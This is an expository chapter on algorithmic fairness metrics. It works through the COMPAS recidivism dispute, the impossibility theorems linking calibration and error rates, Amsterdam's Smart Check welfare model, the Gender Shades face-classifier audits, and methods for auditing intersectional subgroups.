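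## A criminal risk score and the conflict between metrics

Employers seldom learn whether the people they rejected could have done the job, but police records show which defendants were arrested again. An auditor of a criminal risk score can therefore compare error rates as well as selection rates. An audit of this kind in 2016 started a dispute in which both sides had correct figures but disagreed about which ones to use. Mathematicians soon proved that the two sets of figures could agree only in unusual cases.

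### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial program from Northpointe that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters then matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. To calculate error rates, they used 7,214 people and treated any medium or high score as a positive label. The counts and resulting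 rates for Black and white defendants are below.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 72% | 52% |
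| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on COMPAS's errors. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants had received a medium or high score almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants low risk. ProPublica also ran a regression that held age, sex, prior crimes and later recidivism constant, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. Since the regression compares people with the same outcome, it is close to the error-rate comparison with more variables held constant.

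Northpointe cited the last row of the table in its reply. A medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, so the company argued that the score was equally predictive for both. It said ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge looking at a score doesn't yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, so a rate calculated only among people who did not reoffend doesn't help the judge decide the case. ProPublica reviewed the reply and stood by its findings.

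In September 2016, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar case in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed ProPublica's data for 5,278 Black and white defendants and calculated how many people at each risk level were arrested again.

| Risk level | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
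| High | 73% | 75% |

A risk score is calibrated if a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in every group. COMPAS comes close. The exception is the low-risk category, where Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica tested the recidivism scores on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had designed them for people on supervision after their cases were decided. That objection applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the scores on people awaiting trial. Another objection was that ProPublica had reduced three risk levels to two, but the choice of cut-off doesn't matter much. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, Black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to get a false positive.

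### Why both sides had true numbers

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, found the equation that connects the two sets of figures. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses p for the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for precision. The derivation takes three steps.

In a group of N people, p × N reoffend. The score flags a fraction TPR of them, which gives TPR × p × N true positives. The other (1 − p) × N people do not reoffend, and the score flags a fraction FPR of them, which gives FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives.

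Precision fixes the ratio between these two numbers. If 60% of positive labels are correct, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true ones, and in general the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

FPR × (1 − p) ÷ (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

and moving everything except the FPR to the right gives Chouldechova's identity:

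FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The COMPAS figures fit it, as they must:

- Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45
- White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23

The first factor, the odds of reoffending, is 1.6 times as high for Black defendants in these data, and the last, the TPR, is 1.4 times as high. Both raise their FPR. The middle factor, which comes from precision, is slightly lower for Black defendants and so lowers their FPR. The TPR differs because white defendants' scores cluster at the low end of the scale while Black defendants' scores are spread evenly across it, so a single cut-off flags a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffend.

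If precision and the TPR are the same in two groups with different base rates, the FPRs must differ. Redesigning the score cannot prevent this unless its predictions are perfect, which makes the middle factor zero. The next table uses the two base rates from Broward County to show what happens when hypothetical scores equalise any two of the three rates.

| Equal in both groups | Left over | Black defendants | White defendants |
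|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 60%, TPR 60% | FPR | 42% | 26% |
| Precision 60%, FPR 30% | TPR | 42% | 69% |
| TPR 60%, FPR 30% | Precision | 68% | 56% |

The last row shows equalised odds, the condition that ProPublica had reported was violated. Under it, a Black defendant with a positive label would have a 68% chance of a new arrest, compared with 56% for a white defendant with the same label. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the label differently depending on race.

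The identity forces some gap but doesn't determine its size. The real FPR gap was 21 points, while the gap for the imaginary score in the first row is 16. Even an unavoidable gap can do harm. Chouldechova considers a court that gives one penalty to everyone above the cut-off and a lighter one to everyone below. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the FPR gap. If the penalties are ten months apart, a 21-point gap means that Black defendants who would not have reoffended get about two extra months on average. If a high score instead brings help, such as closer support after release, the same gap is an advantage to them.

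### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns positive and negative labels, and depends on a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, when each score is a probability between 0 and 1. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.3, 30% turn out positive.
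- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions for scores correspond to equal TPRs and equal FPRs for labels. All three conditions can hold together only when prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate.

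The reason is short. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate. Write y for the average score of the positives and x for that of the negatives. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the odds p/(1 − p) differ too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if 1 − y is zero. That means every positive gets a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0. With Broward County's base rates, if reoffenders in both groups had an average score of 0.6, the average for people who did not reoffend would be 0.42 among Black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants.

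The second exception, equal base rates, is of limited use. A score can then always satisfy the three conditions by giving everyone the same number, but this would not help a court distinguish between defendants. More informative scores may also exist. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimated risks by intuition would face the same limits as a program.

### Statistical parity against equalised odds

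A different pair of metrics conflicts for a simpler reason. The clinic's classifier satisfied equalised odds exactly and still referred the two groups at rates 21 points apart. Equalised odds gives groups A and B the same TPR and the same FPR, so the only part of the parity gap that remains is the part that comes from unequal base rates:

parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × (base rate of A − base rate of B)

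The gap is zero only if one of the brackets is zero, which means either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, people who deserve a positive label are no more likely to get one than people who don't, as in a lottery.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) illustrate the choice in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* with an invented bank that uses a classifier to preselect mortgage applications. Of 6,000 applicants with long work experience, 2,000 would repay on time, and of 2,000 young applicants, 200 would, so the base rates are 33% and 10%. Each pair of figures in the table lists experienced applicants first and young ones second. Precision is calculated from the other figures.

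| Classifier | TPR | FPR | Selection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 33%, 10% |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% | 54%, 21% |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% | 78%, 23% |
| D | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% | 43%, 23% |

Classifier A satisfies both criteria but is worthless, because it picks 30% of each group regardless of who would repay. B is a real classifier with equalised odds, and its parity gap is 0.4 × 0.23, or about 9 percentage points. C and D each restore parity by worsening one error rate. C approves a larger share of the young applicants who would not repay, and D rejects more than half of the experienced applicants who would.

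Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, are concerned about a Dutch framework for judging whether risk profiling discriminates. The framework recommends a test equivalent to statistical parity and doesn't mention error rates. An agency can pass that test while wrongly flagging one group much more often than another, or fail it when its error rates are equal. The researchers recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on parity. This is sound advice, but agencies tend to use parity when they have no reliable labels, and without labels they have to estimate the base rates.

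### How much room approximation leaves

These results all concern exact equality, which almost no one demands in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that an FPR difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They show that with a small tolerance, many classifiers have nearly equal FPRs, TPRs and precision across groups even when base rates differ moderately, and experiments on five real datasets support this. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) developed a method that adjusts a trained model's predictions to come as close as possible to statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at once. In their experiments, it improved fairness on the several definitions together and reduced performance only slightly.

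Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but their theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. At a tolerance of 5 or 10 points, base rates can still differ considerably and prediction can be far from perfect. For Broward County's base rates, the identity allows a score with precision of 63% for Black defendants and 57% for white defendants, TPRs of 57% and 63%, and FPRs of 35% and 31%. No gap exceeds 6 points. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone could build such a score from the information courts hold. COMPAS has gaps of about 20 points in both error rates, well outside the tolerances Bell and colleagues consider.

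They also found that the conflict can ease when a program may select only a few people. The identity suggests that selecting fewer people shrinks the difference between the groups' FPRs but not necessarily their ratio. Take a score with 60% precision in both groups that catches only 10% of reoffenders in each. The FPRs are 7% for Black defendants and 4% for white defendants, a gap of under 3 points. Their ratio is still 1.6, because whenever precision and the TPR are the same in both groups, the ratio of the FPRs equals the ratio of the odds of reoffending. Whether approximation has solved the problem therefore depends on whether the disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio, a choice that Yeh and colleagues complained researchers make by habit.

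### What an arrest record measures

The base rates used so far may not measure reoffending accurately, because an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does, and some people who reoffend are never caught. ProPublica quotes a 2013 study of another risk score in which the researchers suspected that bias in the justice system "may distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism". Flores and colleagues, who disagree with ProPublica, also write that the difference in base rates reflects the behaviour of both defendants and the criminal justice system, but they say it is not bias in the score.

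This matters for Northpointe's defence because precision is calculated from the same labels. If, as an extreme case, a fifth of the white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended without being caught, spread evenly over the scores, and no Black defendants had, the base rate would be 51% in both groups. Precision would be 67% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The FPRs would stay at 23% and 45%, and the TPRs would be 45% and 72%. Unequal base rates could then no longer explain the gap in error rates, and COMPAS would have been flagging Black defendants too readily. Nobody knows how many reoffenders the police missed in each group, so this example doesn't show whether the real score is unfair. But it shows that a calibrated score can be unfair if the labels are wrong, much as the age-biased callbacks in the résumé experiment hid a bias from the auditor.

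Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the files that ProPublica built to study two-year recidivism. If a file contains too many people with a new arrest, its base rates and precision are too high. The FPR and TPR are less affected, since each is calculated among people with the same outcome.

### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

Some researchers accept the labels and still deny that ProPublica found any unfairness. The best known, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, argue that a group's false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on how the group is treated.

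For example, a court might judge two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people each have a 60% chance of reoffending and 500 have a 20% chance. In group B, 200 have a 60% chance and 800 have a 20% chance. The court knows these risks exactly and detains everyone above 50%. In group A, it detains 500 people, including 200 of the 600 who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 33%. In group B, it detains 200 people, including 80 of the 720 who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 11%.

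The court has treated any two people with the same risk identically, yet group A's FPR is three times group B's. To lower A's FPR to 11%, the court could release two-thirds of the people in A with a 60% risk while detaining everyone in B with that risk. A detained member of B could fairly object. *Fairness in machine learning* questions whether there is a trade-off to worry about, since choosing between calibration and equal FPRs is a dilemma only if both measure something important.

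The argument is convincing if the court knows everyone's risk, but real courts have only estimates, which can be better for one group than another. Suppose the developer has no useful information about individuals in group A and gives them all the group's average, 40%. The score is still calibrated. If the court lowers its threshold to 35%, it detains everyone in group A, so the FPR there is 100%, while the FPR in group B, where the information is good, is still 11%. The gap comes from a lack of information about group A that better data could fix, and a calibration check would not reveal it.

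There is weak evidence that COMPAS separated risks less well among Black defendants than among white defendants. ProPublica found that white defendants with high scores were 3.6 times as likely to reoffend as those with low scores, while for Black defendants the ratio was 3.0. Flores and colleagues replied that this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though the sample had more than 10,000 people and trivial differences tend to pass the threshold in samples that large. An FPR gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason to investigate.

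### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam could draw on all of this literature when it designed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and the city wanted to investigate fewer people who had done nothing wrong. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

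*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the first model's results on four metrics. Lighthouse designed the tests and the city ran them, though the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 53.0% | 34.6% |
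| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth suggests bias against Dutch applicants. These figures imply base rates of about 60% and 47%, so the pattern is nearly the same as in COMPAS. The group with the higher base rate has higher precision and a much higher FPR.

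The city chose the third row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Its denominator is an odd choice because equalising the share does not equalise the risk for innocent people. The share equals the FPR multiplied by the proportion of the group that has done nothing wrong. With these base rates, a share of 15% in both groups would mean an FPR of 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

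To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others, and it did the reverse among applications that had not. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and after the reweighting the false positive shares were almost the same. But the gap in the fourth row grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct. The theorems rule out perfect scores on every metric at once, but a poor model can often improve on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

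In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the first model had wrongly flagged men more often. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding the applications that warranted it.

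The excess investigations probably occurred because the threshold was too low for real use. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. No one has explained why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal may be chance, since each group had few applications, but a correction fitted to one population is also not guaranteed to work in another.

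The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, and went back to relying on its caseworkers. Its tests had found that the caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

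Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, had objected before the pilot began. The Pulitzer Center reports that he wrote to officials that reweighting might reduce the overall bias against migrants but still leave the model discriminating against migrant women, which would be hard to detect with tests on one characteristic at a time.

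## Commercial gender classifiers and intersectional error

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) had already measured the kind of blind spot de Zwart warned about. It tested three commercial programs that label a face in a photograph as male or female, and compared their errors by sex, by skin type and by the two together.

### A benchmark of parliamentarians

A benchmark is a set of labelled examples for testing classifiers, and it gives little evidence of how well a classifier works on people who hardly appear in it. Buolamwini and Gebru checked two face benchmarks that researchers were using. In IJB-A, which the US government released, 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, 86% had lighter skin.

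"Gender Shades" introduced a more balanced face dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, built from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and combining African and Nordic countries gave a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist labelled each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors normally use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, and determined each person's sex from their name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph. The dataset has about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

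In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company, on the portraits. It included a developer from Asia because earlier studies had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each worked better on their own region's population.

### Errors by sex, by skin type and by both

The table gives the share of faces that each program labelled wrongly.

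| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

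Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.9 times its rate for all women and 1.6 times its rate for all darker-skinned people. Face++'s average error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people understated the rate for darker-skinned women (34.5%) and overstated the rate for darker-skinned men (0.7%), which was the lowest of the four subgroups. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors made by each of the three programs.

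Adding the separate effects of sex and skin type doesn't account for these figures. Microsoft's classifier had an error rate 1.7 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women, and 6.0 points higher for darker-skinned men, than for lighter-skinned men. If the two effects added up, its error rate for darker-skinned women would have been 7.7%, but it was 20.8%. The same sum gives 5.9% for Face++ and 18.8% for IBM, also far below the actual rates.

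Older benchmarks would have hidden much of this error. On a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people, the same four error rates would have given Microsoft's program an overall error rate of 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

Poor photographs could explain part of the gap, since default camera settings often suit lighter skin and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, whose parliament has both darker- and lighter-skinned members and consistent, good-quality portraits. Microsoft's program mislabelled 24% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else, so image quality is unlikely to be the main reason. Skin colour may not be the whole reason either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial shape or ways of presenting as a man or a woman may vary with skin type, and that the training data may have contained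 too few examples of some of these.

These programs predict a protected attribute, which affects the choice of metric. Statistical parity between the sexes would make no sense, because a perfect program labels all women female and no men female. Equalised odds by skin type, however, compares exactly the four subgroups. If "female" is the positive label, Microsoft's program had a TPR of 79.2% for darker-skinned people and 98.3% for lighter-skinned people, and an FPR of 6.0% and 0.0% respectively.

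The results table in *Gender Shades* swaps the names of two metrics. It lists the share of women labelled correctly as "positive predictive value", which normally means precision, and it lists precision as "TPR". For example, Microsoft's program mislabelled about 61 of 566 women and 18 of 704 men, so 505 of its 523 "female" labels were right. That is a precision of 96.6%, and the table gives 96.5% as the TPR for women. The swap doesn't affect the error rates above.

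### The re-audit and a newer benchmark

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The table shows the error rate for darker-skinned women minus the rate for lighter-skinned men.

| | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

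The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Overall error fell too, by 6 to 8 points, so the companies did not give up accuracy to close the gap.

The re-audit added two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's program mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 23%, while neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men. The contrast with the first three companies suggests that public criticism pushed them to act, but the evidence is weak because nobody had tested earlier versions of the other two programs.

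In IBM's own test, its new version had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the re-audit. IBM counted only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident. A user who needs a label for every face would get the higher error rate.

Official portraits are also an easy test because the lighting is good and people face the camera. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a more varied benchmark from Sony AI called FHIBE. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom agreed to take part and could withdraw later. Xiang and colleagues used it to test models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or checking whether two pictures show the same person. They also tested general-purpose models that answer questions about images.

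They confirmed biases that earlier studies had reported and found some new ones. Models performed worse on older people, and the general-purpose models made strong stereotypical associations with people's pronouns and ancestry. Gender classification was not among the tasks, so the results can't show whether the 2018 gaps have narrowed further. Intersectional gaps have also appeared in other uses of image classifiers, including chest X-rays and British police face searches, where one gap between Black women and Black men was 25-fold.

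### How equal averages hide a disparity

The marginal error rates in the 2017 audit understated the error for darker-skinned women, but they did show a problem. In other cases, marginal figures can miss the problem entirely. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four subgroups are equal in size, the selection rates are as follows.

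| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The statistical parity difference is zero by race and by sex, yet the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man. The disparity disappears because a marginal gap is an average of the gaps within subgroups. Men's acceptance rate is 100 points higher than women's among Black people and 100 points lower among white people, which averages to zero.

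This result depends on the subgroups being equal in size. If there were twice as many Black men as people in each of the other subgroups, the selection rate would be 67% for Black people and 50% for white people, and an audit by race would show a difference.

Averaging had a milder effect on Microsoft's result. The error rate for women was 14.8 percentage points higher than for men among darker-skinned people and 1.7 points higher among lighter-skinned people. The overall gap of 8.1 points describes neither group well.

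Kearns and colleagues call the problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can be deliberate, but it can also happen by accident, because forcing a classifier to satisfy parity by race and by sex does not ensure parity for Black women.

### Subgroup fairness and the weight for size

One response is to require parity for many subgroups at once. It can't apply to every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can describe, such as "women over 60". A classifier satisfies **statistical parity subgroup fairness** if, for every such subgroup g,

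P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

Here P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, the two terms between the bars are the selection rates of the whole population and of the subgroup, and γ is the largest violation the auditor will accept. A parallel condition compares false positive rates (FPRs) and weights their difference by the share of the population that is in the subgroup and has a negative true label.

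The weight greatly reduces the measured violation for small subgroups. Suppose a subgroup makes up 2% of the population and its selection rate is 30 points below average. The violation is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 points. In a population of 10,000, the subgroup has 200 members, and 60 fewer of them are selected than would be at the average rate. These 60 people make up 0.6% of the population.

If γ is one point, the classifier passes. It would fail with a gap of only 3 points in a subgroup of 40%, which counts as 1.2 points. The measure weights a disparity by the share of people it affects, so it can overlook a severe disparity that affects few. Kearns and colleagues justify the weight on the grounds that nobody can reliably estimate a tiny subgroup's selection rate. But in a dataset of a million people, a subgroup of 2% has 20,000 members, which is enough for a reliable estimate, and the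 weight still shrinks a 30-point gap to 0.6 points. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting the unweighted gap together with the subgroup's size.

### Searching millions of subgroups

With two or three protected attributes, an auditor can check every combination, but each further attribute multiplies the number of combinations. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses US census records for 138,554 people, with 12 protected attributes. These attributes define more than 56 million possible subgroups, or about 400 for every person in the dataset.

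Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in the theory of computation, no algorithm can always find an unfairly treated subgroup in a reasonable time. They showed that this search is essentially the same problem as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the rule "women over 60" predicts rejections better than chance, then women over 60 have a lower selection rate than others. Conversely, if a subgroup's disparity is large enough, membership in it can be used as a rule to predict decisions. Learning the best such rule is hard in the worst case, even when rules can only join attributes with "and".

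Searching for fairness violations may be much easier on real data than in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression methods to search for violations while training a classifier on data about crime in American communities. They obtained roughly equal false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes. But these methods are not guaranteed to find a violation when one exists.

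Němeček and colleagues replaced the shortcut with mixed-integer optimisation, which handles problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Given enough time, it can prove that it has found the worst subgroup. On five sets of census data from California, it consistently found subgroups with larger violations than the software of Kearns and colleagues did, even in five-minute runs. An auditor who relied on the older software could therefore have passed a classifier that fails the test.

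They also used the method to train fair classifiers without imposing 56 million conditions. The program first finds an accurate classifier, then looks for a subgroup for which it violates the limit, adds a condition for that subgroup and starts again. It never needed more than 47 conditions. Accuracy fell modestly, and in some cases hardly at all. On new data, the violations were slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

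These were simple linear models trained on 10,000 records, with up to four hours of training for each. An image classifier has far too many parameters for this kind of training. But the search for the worst subgroup needs only the classifier's decisions and people's protected attributes, so an auditor could run that search on any classifier.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues took a different approach, correcting the scores, at about the same time as the work on gerrymandering. Their definition, **multicalibration**, requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection. Kearns and colleagues describe it as the calibration counterpart of their own definition. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that is efficient provided that the underlying learning problem can be solved, so multicalibration faces the same worst-case difficulty.

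Multicalibration doesn't require equal base rates, because calibration within groups is only one of the three conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. It also rules out some scores that ordinary calibration allows, such as the court score that gave everyone in group A the average risk of 40%. If 60% of young men and 20% of older women in group A reoffend, that score fails multicalibration when the collection includes those subgroups. But multicalibration still depends on accurate labels, and it doesn't equalise error rates.

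### When a subgroup is too small to measure

Even an auditor with unlimited computing power would run out of people. If a classifier's true FPR in a subgroup is p and the auditor measures it on n people with negative true labels, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true false positive rate is 5% and the auditor tests 100 people, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The auditor would need 1,900 people to reduce the standard error to half a point.

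Sampling error is too small to explain the large gaps in the parliamentary benchmark. Microsoft's error rate of 20.8% on 271 darker-skinned women has a standard error of 2.5 points. The South African results are less certain because they include only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Two of the programs made no errors on lighter-skinned people in that group, but zero errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

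Groups shrink quickly as more attributes are combined. Sorting the images in FHIBE by pronoun, age and skin tone gives 92 groups with a median of 42 images. Adding ancestry, which FHIBE divides into 20 world subregions, gives 1,234 groups with a median of 9. In a group of 9 images, each misclassified image adds about 11 percentage points to the error rate.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing a fixed threshold for the parity difference with a statistical test that adjusts to subgroup size. The auditor counts the people selected and rejected inside the subgroup and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, a standard formula gives a 95% range for the parity difference. If any count is smaller, the auditor starts by assuming that every split between the four categories is equally likely, updates that assumption with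 the counts, and simulates thousands of plausible selection rates to get the range. In both cases, the auditor reports a violation only if the range excludes zero.

The method also shows when no result could be conclusive. If a classifier rejects 30% of people overall, a subgroup of 10 needs at least 6 rejections before the test detects a disadvantage. If it rejects half of everyone, the subgroup needs 9. If it rejects 90%, the subgroup must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because unanimous rejection is then quite likely by chance. Even if the classifier treated everyone alike, there would be a 12% probability that it rejected all members of a subgroup of 20.

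In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, which includes this work, Ferrara (2026) reports that audits with fixed thresholds frequently raise false alarms about small intersectional groups and miss significant disparities in larger ones. Statistical tests can also raise false alarms. An auditor who tests 1,234 groups separately at the 5% level could get about 60 from a perfectly fair classifier, and should apply a stricter level when testing that many. If a subgroup is too small to test, the auditor can't conclude that the classifier treats it fairly, and should collect more data about it, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they chose parliaments with many darker-skinned women.

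### Subgroups defined by the photograph

The subgroups so far have been defined by protected attributes, but an image classifier can fail on certain people only under certain conditions, such as bad light. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, look for these failures by combining race, age and sex with features of the picture. They mention pose and background, but their experiments cover lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses.

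They trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to classify gender on three public face datasets. Where a dataset had no labels for lighting or image quality, they estimated lighting from brightness and quality from sharpness, and divided each into low, medium and high. The table compares overall accuracy with accuracy in the combined subgroup where it was lowest.

| Collection | ResNet-50, overall | ResNet-50, worst subgroup | ViT-B/16, overall | ViT-B/16, worst subgroup |
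|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 92.8% | 71.7% | 93.0% | 71.4% |
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 65.9% | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 91.4% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

Picture conditions explain only part of the drop on FairFace. ResNet-50 correctly classified 83.4% of all low-quality pictures there, 9 points below its overall accuracy, but its accuracy on the worst combined subgroup was 21 points below the overall figure.

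Small samples make the exact gaps uncertain. Aslam and colleagues excluded subgroups below a minimum size, but the percentages suggest that the remaining ones were still small. ResNet-50's accuracy of 65.91% on UTKFace matches 29 correct answers out of 44, and its 71.74% on FairFace matches 33 out of 46. If those were the real counts, the standard errors are about 7 percentage points. Chance is still very unlikely to explain such large drops, even after a search through hundreds of subgroups. ResNet-50's CelebA result is much weaker evidence. It matches 3 errors in 35 pictures, which a classifier equally accurate for everyone would produce in about one in 150 subgroups of that size.

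The minimum subgroup size can also leave out groups on which a classifier does badly. On CelebA, ResNet-50 classified 89.3% of blurry pictures correctly, compared with 91.4% for its worst combined subgroup. If the combined subgroups split the blurry pictures into smaller groups, at least one of those groups must have had an accuracy of 89.3% or less, so it was probably below the minimum size.

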